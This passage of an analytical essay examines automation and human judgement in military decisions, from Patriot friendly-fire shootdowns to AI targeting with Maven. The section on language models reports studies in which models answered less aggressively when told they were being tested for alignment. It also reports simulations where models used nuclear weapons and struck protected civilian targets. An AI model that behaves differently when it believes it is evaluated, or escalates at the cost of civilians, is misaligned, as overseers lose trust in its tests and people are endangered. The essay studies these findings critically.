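Lindsay (2023) has since given a different reason to expect little automation in battle. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that commercial AI depends on institutions that people rarely notice, such as shared data standards, enforceable contracts and broad agreement about goals. A ride-sharing company can automate routes and bills because the maps are standardised, it has records of many earlier trips, and driver and passenger both want to reach the same address. In war, each side tries to destroy or falsify what the other relies on, and people on the same side often disagree about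 their aims.

Lindsay argues that full automation may be feasible if people can specify a decision as "if X then Y" and have plenty of data to tell X from everything else. He tests war against eight conditions for successful machine learning set out by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of examples, clear feedback, no need to explain how a decision was made, and a pattern that does not change quickly. War fits nearly all of them poorly. Only tolerance for error seems easier to meet, because armies constantly make mistakes and carry on, though this does not apply to nuclear weapons or hostage rescues. Lindsay adds that if AI does make war faster, the patterns will also change faster, which will undermine one of the conditions AI needs.

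He finds the same worry in the 1980s, when the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. Parnas observed that programmers normally make military software reliable by repairing it in the field, sometimes flying out to ships by helicopter. A missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, so the software would have to work the first time, against decoys whose characteristics nobody could know beforehand.

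Parnas was writing about older technology, and some of Lindsay's case is also out of date. One of Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's eight conditions is that a task needs no long chain of reasoning based on broad background knowledge, but language models now handle such chains much better than the systems they had in mind in 2017. Newer models still have problems with changing patterns, missing examples and an enemy who falsifies data.

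Lindsay leaves room for some automation in war, because armies have drills, doctrine and standard procedures, and even enemies share geography and some restraints. He expects automation to succeed to the extent that a task is institutionalised in this way, which makes supply, medicine, personnel and intelligence analysis better candidates than combat. Aegis fits this explanation well, since a ship's officers spend months making a small part of war regular enough for a machine. The claim would be easier to test if researchers could measure how institutionalised a task is without first looking at whether automation worked.

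### When people judge badly

All of this assumes that the person who remains involved in the decision judges well. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader, describes a case where he did not, during a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. By the twentieth hour, his men had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio traffic indicated that the enemy was tracking them and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. One Ranger suffered a gunshot wound, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

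Ramos had time to ask for confirmation and got it, though it may have been weaker evidence than it seemed. If three independent sources are each wrong one time in ten, all three will be wrong together only once in a thousand. But two teams looking at the same distant movement after hearing the same warning can easily make the same mistake, and the chance that all the sources are wrong may be closer to one in ten. Exhausted people under fire will struggle to notice that their sources are not independent.

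Ramos accepts that software comparing the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still thinks it would be a mistake to let a machine decide. In his view, autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but AI cannot replace people in close ground combat because it computes and does not judge.

His own case supports this less well than it supports the need for better information. The Rangers on the ridge agreed about values, since they all wanted to avoid shooting other Rangers, but they didn't know who was at the spot they were aiming at. A reliable device for locating friendly troops would have helped them more than wisdom. But a machine given only the same intercepts and the same two reports would quite possibly have fired too, and faster. The episode's clearest lesson about keeping a person in the decision comes from what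 happened next, when Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

DeWees and colleagues list further human weaknesses, including overconfidence, attention to sunk costs, and a tendency to choose differently when the same risk is reworded. They add that algorithms can pick up the same biases from data produced by people.

### Can a language model weigh the context?

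Scharre's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that older automatic systems did only what they were programmed to do, whereas a language model can take in the context and stakes of a situation, and developers can train it to be flexibly cautious. She suggested that such a model might have reasoned as well as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 rightly disbelieved a warning of American missiles. "They might, maybe," Scharre answered, but he said the question was how reliably they would do it.

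He gave two reasons for doubt. First, AI systems often do badly outside the range of their training, and nobody has training data for a surprise attack because nobody knows what the next one will look like. Second, nobody can check the system's answers the way developers can check an image classifier's. A system might report a 70 per cent chance of attack and give a plausible explanation, but this might not reflect how it arrived at the number.

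To establish with such a check, at 95 per cent confidence, that a system fails less than once in a thousand cases, a tester needs about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. Simulated trials count only to the extent that the simulation resembles real conditions. A navy can test a ship's radar against thousands of simulated missiles with roughly accurate physics, but nobody can produce 3,000 realistic surprise attacks.

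No officer has practised on thousands of real surprise attacks either, so it would be unfair to reject a machine only because it lacks such a record. People still have some advantage, because armies have long experience of how officers behave in related crises, and different officers make different mistakes, while copies of one model may all make the same one.

Researchers have begun to measure how language models behave in simulated military decisions. In the largest and simplest of three recent experiments, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 current models to rate, as the leader of a country, their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost as either high or low, which gives 32 combinations. Each model answered each combination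 ten times. He then repeated the experiment with one sentence added at the start, telling the model that he was testing it for alignment with human values, which brought the total to 12,800 answers.

The average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3. It fell for every model, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview it dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, but when the sentence was included, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12. This change happened mainly because success and domestic support counted for less, and there was no clear sign that the models in general gave more weight to civilians.

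Chupilkin stresses that the task was artificial and that the result does not show deception. People might also answer more carefully if they knew somebody was testing their values, and he had no human group for comparison. The result still matters to a military because a model that gives acceptable answers in an evaluation may apply different priorities when nothing in its instructions looks like an evaluation, so passing the test is weaker evidence than it appears.

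Time pressure can have a similar effect. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when it was losing.

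Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was passive, lost every game against the other models and rarely used nuclear weapons. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. Its opponents had learned to predict restraint and were unprepared for the change. Payne cautions that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the particular scenarios they came with. The number of games was also small, and a contest that ends with a winner discourages concessions. Even so, anyone who had tested the model only without a deadline would have misjudged how it would act under time pressure, which is when a military would most want to use it.

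*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes 90 simulated conflicts in which language models could choose targets that the law plainly protects. Three older models each played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing from 30 actions that included strikes on hospitals, refugee camps and residential areas. At least one civilian strike occurred in a sixth of the runs with Gemini 2.5, about a third with GPT-4o and two thirds with LLaMA 3.1. The models also accepted more civilian harm over time. The average expected deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

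Those shares make the strikes sound more frequent than they were. A run allowed up to 252 actions, and even LLaMA 3.1 averaged only 3.5 civilian strikes per run, or about 1.4 per cent of that maximum. The casualty figures are rough estimates based on a few historical strikes, and newer models may well do better. But an officer who proposed bombing a hospital once in every few hundred decisions would lose his job, and the growing tolerance for harm would worry any commander in a long campaign.

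None of the three experiments had human players. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario and were easily swayed by how it was presented. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes another early experiment, in which all five models were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. These studies give good reason to doubt that language models are reliable in such decisions so far. They are weaker evidence about systems that militaries have specially trained, and about the many cases in which a model would only advise.

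### What no amount of data would settle

Even if no rule can settle a decision in advance, a machine may still be able to make it. Rules fail in situations their authors did not foresee, but a language model can interpret a vague order when such a situation arises, much as a lieutenant does. It might recognise the girl with the goats as a child and suggest moving away. Ramos may be right that today's systems would do this badly in a ruined street, but his evidence does not show that machines always will.

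Progress is easiest to measure on tasks that can be scored. *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a wargame-based test of strategic reasoning, reports how often a language-model agent beat demonstration opponents in 16 scenarios. The agent won between 5 and 65 per cent of its games, depending on the scenario, and about 41 per cent on average. That is a mediocre result, but developers can see this from the scores and work on improving it. They can also score systems on spotting rifles, locating friendly troops and perhaps, with enough confirmed cases, estimating who is a fighter.

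A government cannot determine from a score how many civilian deaths it should accept to destroy a bridge, or how much risk its own sailors should run to avoid a war. A machine could propose an answer, or even predict what most citizens would say, but adopting the answer is still a choice about what matters, and somebody has to be accountable for it afterwards. People can make that choice in advance for situations they foresee. In other situations, they can make it at the time or let a machine's interpretation replace their own.

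Sometimes nobody is available to make a decision when it arises. Scharre's example, in Harvard International Review, is a robotic aircraft that has lost its link to its controller in enemy airspace and finds a truck that could be carrying either missiles or refugees. If the military has allowed the aircraft to attack only unambiguous targets, such as a particular type of air-defence radar, it will leave the truck alone and may miss a real launcher. If the military has also allowed it to attack ambiguous targets, software will decide what the truck is and whether to risk an attack, and the officer who launched the aircraft will find out later.

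## Can a person catch the machine's mistake in the time available?

The usual safeguard against a machine's mistake is a person who must approve each shot or can stop it. That person helps only if they can discover the mistake before the missile hits. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft even though trained crews were at the consoles.

Patriot is a ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. In its semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, while in its automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Its task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, but batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

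### A Tornado on its way home

At 23:48 GMT on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado bomber was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and showed it on the crew's screen coming straight at the battery. The crew queried it using identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a friendly aircraft's equipment automatically answers a coded radio signal, but received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

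US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and nobody faced discipline. Most of the causes were things other people had done, or failed to do, before that minute began. The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world and was broad enough to fit a bomber coming in to land. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could have sent a second, unencrypted type of query, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and never saw the wider picture of air traffic.

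A minute may be enough time to catch a mistake. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had seen nothing to contradict it. The computer had already used the aircraft's lack of an IFF reply to classify the track, so anyone who took that silence as confirmation was counting the same evidence twice.

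### The order to get ready

Commanders then tried to add a human check by keeping the batteries in automatic mode but putting their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns, describes this arrangement in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

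The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises a different account from Central Command, in which one battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and a second made the same mistake seconds later. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. If Hawley is right, the tactical director could have prevented the shot by remembering which mode the batteries were in. That would not have helped in Central Command's account, because the operators believed the jet was a missile and meant to shoot it down. In both accounts the evidence for a missile came from Patriot units with similar radars and software, so their agreement, like that of Ramos's two teams in Afghanistan, was weak confirmation.

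Scharre writes in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that people were in the loop in both incidents, but that automation was part of why they did not understand how the system worked. That fits Hawley's version of the F/A-18 shootdown, in which the standby switch had come to control firing and the person who gave the order did not realise it. It fits the Tornado less well, because the crew that shot it down knew they were firing but had no reason to hold fire.

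The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers authorised the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. By luck, there were no more Iraqi missiles to stop. Scharre considers the loss of trust even more damaging than the shootdowns. It caused no documented harm in 2003, but in a longer war it would have left troops without a defence that had worked well against the missiles it was built to stop.

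### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

That defence had done its main job. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of them caused damage or deaths. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

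Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of how well the Army had fitted the system to its users, counted eleven engagements by US batteries. Two of the eleven, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Those two shootdowns came in 41,000 sorties, a rate of about one in 20,000, so a crew could easily have watched friendly traffic throughout the war without seeing a mistake. Errors made up a large share of engagements because real missiles were rare, as hostile objects are in a busy strait in peacetime. With nine real missiles, keeping friendly aircraft down to one engagement in a hundred would have required an error rate of only one in roughly 450,000 flights.

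The record was worse for anti-radiation missiles. The only target that US batteries engaged as one was the Tornado. A single case proves little about the software, but it suggests that crews had much less reason to believe the symbol for an anti-radiation missile than the symbol for a ballistic missile.

Patriot's designers had prepared for a different kind of war. The Defense Science Board thought a largely automatic procedure would suit a heavy missile attack, in which most of what the radar detects is hostile. According to Hawley, a contractor's engineer told him the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft would be that high, but they are common at the lower altitudes where Patriot works. Hawley says the Army never fully grasped the difference.

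### When the computer had it right

In July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, a passenger jet, over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, present the disaster as a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In their account, the ship's Aegis system, in semi-automatic mode, misidentified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The airliner was sending civilian radar and radio signals, but none of the eighteen people in the command crew disputed the identification, and they authorised the shot.

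That account leaves out how the case differs from Patriot. The ship's system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner does after take-off, while members of the crew wrongly reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. Checking the altitude again might have saved the airliner, but distrusting the computer more would not have.

A person added as a check can introduce mistakes as well as remove them. People who expect an attack tend to interpret what they see as evidence of one, and a number that changes every few seconds is easy to misread when several people are talking at once. The Patriot crews needed information their computer did not have, but the crew of the Vincennes already had the crucial fact aboard, and more data on more screens could have made it harder to notice.

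### Friendly fire since 2024

Newer equipment has not ended these accidents. Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was escorting, and narrowly missed a second. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the jet was identified aboard the Gettysburg as one of those cruise missiles. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the Navy's 152-page investigation found a rapid series of missteps, preceded by a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. These findings closely resemble the British findings about Patriot two decades earlier.

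A larger incident occurred during the 2026 war with Iran, though it may have had little to do with automation. At the start of March, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during Iranian drone attacks. Central Command confirmed that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake and that all six crew members were safe, according to SlashGear's *This American Fighter Jet Has Never Lost An In-Air Battle*. Valduga (2026) reported in September, in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, that Congressional Research Service figures also list the three as lost to friendly fire.

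It is less certain who fired. People first suspected a ground battery, but Wall Street Journal sources cited in Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky* pointed to a single Kuwaiti pilot in an F/A-18. The damage to the jets and the survival of all three crews also fit small air-to-air missiles better than large ground-launched ones. Investigators were checking whether the jets' identification signals worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew their routes and whether the two forces could talk to each other.

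If the press accounts are right, a person in a cockpit decided to fire, and the case shows that faulty identification and poor coordination are just as dangerous when people do the shooting. It is not evidence against automatic defences. An Iranian drone had recently killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, and the Kuwaiti forces were on high alert, with the sky full of aircraft, missiles and drones.

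### Why people go along with a wrong answer

The best-known experiments on automation bias took place in flight simulators. In a study from the late 1990s that French and Lindsay describe, Linda Skitka and her colleagues gave some participants a computer aid that announced problems. They told the participants that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the other cockpit instruments were completely reliable. Participants with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the problems it did not announce, while those without it noticed 97 per cent of the same problems. Psychologists call it an error of omission when people fail to act because an automated aid did not alert them.

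A small 1992 NASA simulator study found errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction. An electronic checklist advised flight crews to shut down the first engine because of fire damage, although the ordinary gauges indicated that the second engine was in worse condition. Three quarters of these crews shut down the first engine, compared with one quarter of the crews who used a paper checklist. Recordings showed that the crews with the electronic checklist also discussed much less information before acting. Unlike the Patriot crews, they had a second source of information in the gauges, but they mostly didn't consult it.

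These results do not mean that the aids did more harm than good. Suppose an aid announces a share *a* of all problems and that people deal with every problem it announces. If they notice 59 per cent of the others, the total share they catch is

a + 0.59 × (1 − a)

This exceeds the 97 per cent that people caught unaided only if *a* is above about 93 per cent. A pilot therefore does better with a very good aid than alone, but worse with a mediocre one.

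People who stop checking a reliable aid can still miss fewer problems than they would without it. If the aid announces 99 per cent of problems and people catch none of the rest, they miss 1 per cent, compared with 3 per cent unaided. *From Reliability to Fit* cites an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. Each problem the aid misses is more dangerous when nobody is looking for it, but fewer are missed overall. The argument has more force in war, because an enemy who learns which attacks the aid misses can use them more often.

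*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion article in Stanford's student newspaper, describes newer research on conversational AI from the Wharton business school. Users followed an AI assistant's wrong answers about three quarters of the time, and they reported more confidence in their answers even after the assistant had misled them. A 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that they would accept a wrong answer rather than override it.

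Tripling the odds raises the probability less than threefold. If people accept wrong answers half the time, the odds are one to one, and tripling them to three to one raises the acceptance rate to 75 per cent. If the rate is already 75 per cent, tripling the odds raises it to 90 per cent. Gupta's article does not give the rate without a time limit, the number of participants or the questions they answered, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

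None of these experiments tested soldiers operating weapons. The Wharton participants were ordinary users of AI, while the NASA crews were doing something closer to their usual work. A soldier has more training than an ordinary user and much more reason to be careful, but also has to cope with more fear, more noise and an enemy who may be trying to deceive him. The incidents of 2003 show that trained crews can make the same kinds of error, but not how often, because nobody recorded when crews correctly doubted the system.

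### Boredom and lost skill

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre in Texas, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that it is unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance from people who monitor a machine. They have less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch, and when something goes wrong they are slower to notice it and need time to work out what is happening. In the Tornado's case, the operators would have had to do all of this within one minute.

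A supervisor who has done the job by hand might recover faster, but automation can erode that experience. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles over twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had atrophied. This evidence comes from real crews, but the briefing attributed the problem partly to the choice of what to practise. A force with a less automatic system could also have trained for the wrong threat.

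Automation and poor training reinforced each other. According to Hawley, Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made the Army complacent. It then cut crew training and put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills" and concluded that the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Hawley's 2007 review adds that operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft and missiles, but that the training never covered this.

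Hawley had warned about most of this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he had some interest in finding that he was right, but the official inquiries support him on the main points. He also thinks the crews deserve little of the blame, since they did what the Army had trained them to do.

French and Lindsay extend the worry to moral skill. Many armed forces teach ethics as habits, such as courage and integrity, that people acquire through practice. If software makes the decisions, officers get less practice and may be unprepared when the software is unavailable or wrong. This is plausible, but French and Lindsay argue it from Aristotle and offer no measurements. Automation also removes little moral practice when a sailor no longer aims at each incoming missile by hand, but a great deal when an officer no longer asks who is inside a building.

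### Rejecting a right answer

A crew that learns to doubt the machine may also doubt it when it is right. Hawley warns about operators who trust a system too little to give it the freedom a situation requires. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, a crew that insists on examining each one will be overwhelmed. The Air Force's restrictions after the second Patriot shootdown applied the same distrust to a whole force, and in 2017 Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in place.

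Sometimes a person should not intervene. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the correct angle more reliably than even an elite pilot, whose corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy can be confident about this because the launch is nearly the same every time and nobody is trying to imitate it. Air-defence crews seldom work under such conditions.

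Suppose a second look in the eleven Patriot engagements of 2003 had saved one of the two friendly aircraft, but had also led crews to reject a real missile one time in ten. With nine real missiles, it would have let through 0.9 on average. Saving a bomber and its crew would clearly be worth letting through a missile that landed in the desert, but not one that hit a full barracks. A check has to be judged by both kinds of error, which a military can't do if it investigates only its friendly-fire incidents.

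### Making the check work

A human check on a fast weapon is worthless if it consists only of a person's presence. Hawley found that officials considered the rule requiring "positive human control" satisfied as long as somebody was sitting at the console, and Kahn says the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security. Some people have concluded from the Patriot incidents that any human check on a fast weapon is worthless, but a check that relies on mere presence fails for particular reasons, and most of these can be changed.

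Let r again be the share of false firings that a person prevents. It is the product of three probabilities,

r = t × s × a

where t is the chance that the person has time to look for a contradiction, s is the chance that they then find one, and a is the chance that they then refuse to fire. Take an isolated battery with invented values of 0.9 for t, 0.1 for s and 0.9 for a. Its crew would prevent only about 8 per cent of false firings. Unlimited time, with t at 1, would raise this only to 9 per cent. A data link that raised s to 0.5 would bring it to about 40 per cent. If the crew had no time at all, neither the link nor their willingness to refuse would make any difference.

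Earlier warning can give a crew more time, and so can a decision not to respond as fast as possible. The Tornado's crew would probably have lived if the battery had waited for part of the minute it had. If the missile had been real, though, the battery's crew might have died because they waited. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which reduce the need for hurried decisions because a battery's crew can know in advance where to expect friendly aircraft.

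The second source was the weakest part in 2003, and much of the remedy was ordinary maintenance and planning. The Board found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises. It also found that people assumed Patriot, the Navy's ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft routinely shared what they detected, when the necessary links did not exist. After the Tornado inquiry, the British commander in chief recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit display a warning whenever the equipment failed. Both measures would give Patriot's crews a better chance of discovering that its software was wrong, although they would not improve the software itself.

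Making refusal possible is harder, because formal permission is not enough. The rules allowed the Tornado battery to fire but did not require it to, and the crew's training favoured firing. In the F/A-18 case, the Army later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Central Command took no disciplinary action, and Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and a product of hindsight. An army that teaches people to trust a machine without question, and then blames them for doing so, holds them responsible for a decision they had little practical power over.

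The Board's call for operators to have more control over Patriot can be reconciled with Hawley's doubt that people can reliably supervise such systems at all. Hawley's doubt concerns people who watch a screen for hours and must suddenly overrule the system, while the Board wanted crews to take part in the engagement and understand what the system was doing. Hawley also wants crews to practise on difficult cases so that they learn when to trust the system. This is slower and more expensive than teaching a drill, and simulators help only if someone can imagine the strange situations in which crews will have to intervene.

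The Army acted on some of this. By 2017, according to Hawley, it had added oversight to Patriot's firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it had not substantially lengthened the training, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

A military could measure how well its checks work by inserting both false and real tracks into exercises without telling the crews, and counting how many of each they refuse. Hawley reports that when the Army tested new Patriot software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

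## What happens to judgement when software chooses what the commander sees?

One Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Officers choosing what to bomb usually have hours or days, so a military can leave the decision to them and use software to get them better information sooner. Such software helps largely by reducing how much they have to review. Nobody can study ten thousand satellite images in a morning, for example, so the software might select forty, and the officer then judges only those forty.

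### How a target reaches a commander

The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, has become the US military's main tool of this kind. It combines more than 150 data inputs in one display, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg News investigation in the Los Angeles Times. A speaker in a Carnegie Endowment discussion traced the system to the idea of a white dot on a map that an officer could click to get coordinates for a strike. Every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in one region or field) now has it.

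A dot is convenient because it leaves out the work that produced it. Suppose a satellite photographs a long vehicle under some trees. The vehicle could be a missile launcher or a water tanker. The table follows it through a simplified version of the process. It is hard to tell from public sources how much information Maven itself preserves at each step.

| Step | What happens | What drops out | How the commander could recover it |
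|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | A satellite photographs the vehicle at ten in the morning | What it did at other hours | Order another look, if there is time |
| Detection | Software marks it as a launcher | The second-best guess, and every object that scored too low to mark | Send an analyst back to the stored image |
| Fusion | The system joins the image to an intercepted call and an old database entry | How old each item is, and whether the sources are independent | Open the original reports, if the record links to them |
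| Ranking | The vehicle comes third on a list of 200 | Anything the score does not count, such as talks with a local leader | Ask how the score works and read further down the list |
| Recommendation | The screen shows an aircraft, a bomb and a time | Other weapons, waiting, and not striking at all | Ask for alternatives |
| Approval | An officer accepts | His doubts, unless he records them | Ask him before the aircraft arrives |

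At the detection step, the software might give a 55 per cent chance that a vehicle is a launcher and a 45 per cent chance that it is a tanker. A commander who wants to be 90 per cent sure before bombing near houses would hold fire. If the screen shows only the word "launcher", he can't apply his own standard.

Fusion can make weak evidence look strong. If the translator of the intercepted call thought it was about missiles because the database listed a missile unit nearby, the call and the database entry are one piece of evidence, but the screen shows them as two.

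Most of the information that software leaves out of the commander's view still exists somewhere, so he could recover it if he had a reason to look. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) describes a training exercise in which he helped play the enemy. His side's AI system was monitoring a hotel's cameras and failed to track a man who left by a side exit in a simple disguise with his head lowered. It moved that camera down its list and promoted better matches elsewhere. When another sensor later suggested that the man had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk. To identify the man, the analyst needed the stored footage, a separate reason for suspicion and enough time to search.

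### The evidence that it helps

Staffs used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes, officials told Bloomberg. Pfaff cites a 2024 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which says that with AI, the fire support staff of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did with 20 people what had taken significantly more in the Iraq War. Both figures measure effort, which can also fall when a staff chooses targets badly.

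The US Air Force has tried to measure quality as well. In 2025 it ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software and military staff solved the same planning problems. The Air Force said that in the first experiment AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. Probasco and her colleagues at CSET found that commanders most want help from software with operational-level decisions, which are broader than the problems in these experiments.

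In the second experiment, people and software planned strikes on a set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. But a general on the project's team said that some of the software's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The Air Force's own account, from Air University, was more favourable. It said the software was about as accurate as people and that two companies had each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. It also said that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting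 Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* noted the difference in tone between the general and the press release.

If a person needs two minutes to check a plan for subtle errors, ten plans take 20 minutes, which is longer than the staff needed to write three of their own. If 70 per cent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would still be bad, and even at 90 per cent there would be 600 bad ones. A planner who needs only one good plan can stop at the first that passes, but he still has to recognise it, and the time he spends checking limits how much he gains from the machine's speed.

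The third experiment supplied the best-known figures. The Air Force's account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that machine recommendations came up to 90 per cent faster and that 97 per cent of the best system's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the standard. Henley doesn't say how many plans there were or how they were judged. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) explains the standard as essentially whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces, so a plan could meet it and still be a bad idea.

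Even if people had produced only 25 plans, the margin of error around 48 per cent would be about 20 points either way, which would still leave a wide gap. The missing number of cases therefore matters less than other problems with the comparison. Six companies and one Air Force team entered tools, and the 97 per cent is the best entrant's result, while the 48 per cent describes the people in general. The winning company had also tidied every spreadsheet beforehand and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026).

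The people were working outside their specialities. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare, and one participant was a fairly junior airman with two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of reading, which people forgot or misremembered under pressure. "The computer does not forget," said Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project. Weather affected the exercise only when staff added it by hand, for example by closing an airfield, so this was a weak test of the mistake found in the second experiment.

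Ohlund acknowledged most of these limits. He said that none of the tools was ready for use and that writing possible plans is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out. One officer who took part called some of the machine's plans "about 80% solutions", which seems a fair summary of the evidence so far. Software with well-prepared data can give a hurried staff a good first draft, but the experiments provide little evidence on whether officers then make better decisions.

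### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, an average of about 300 a day after the first day, according to US Central Command figures cited by Vision of Humanity. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials have confirmed that Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons.

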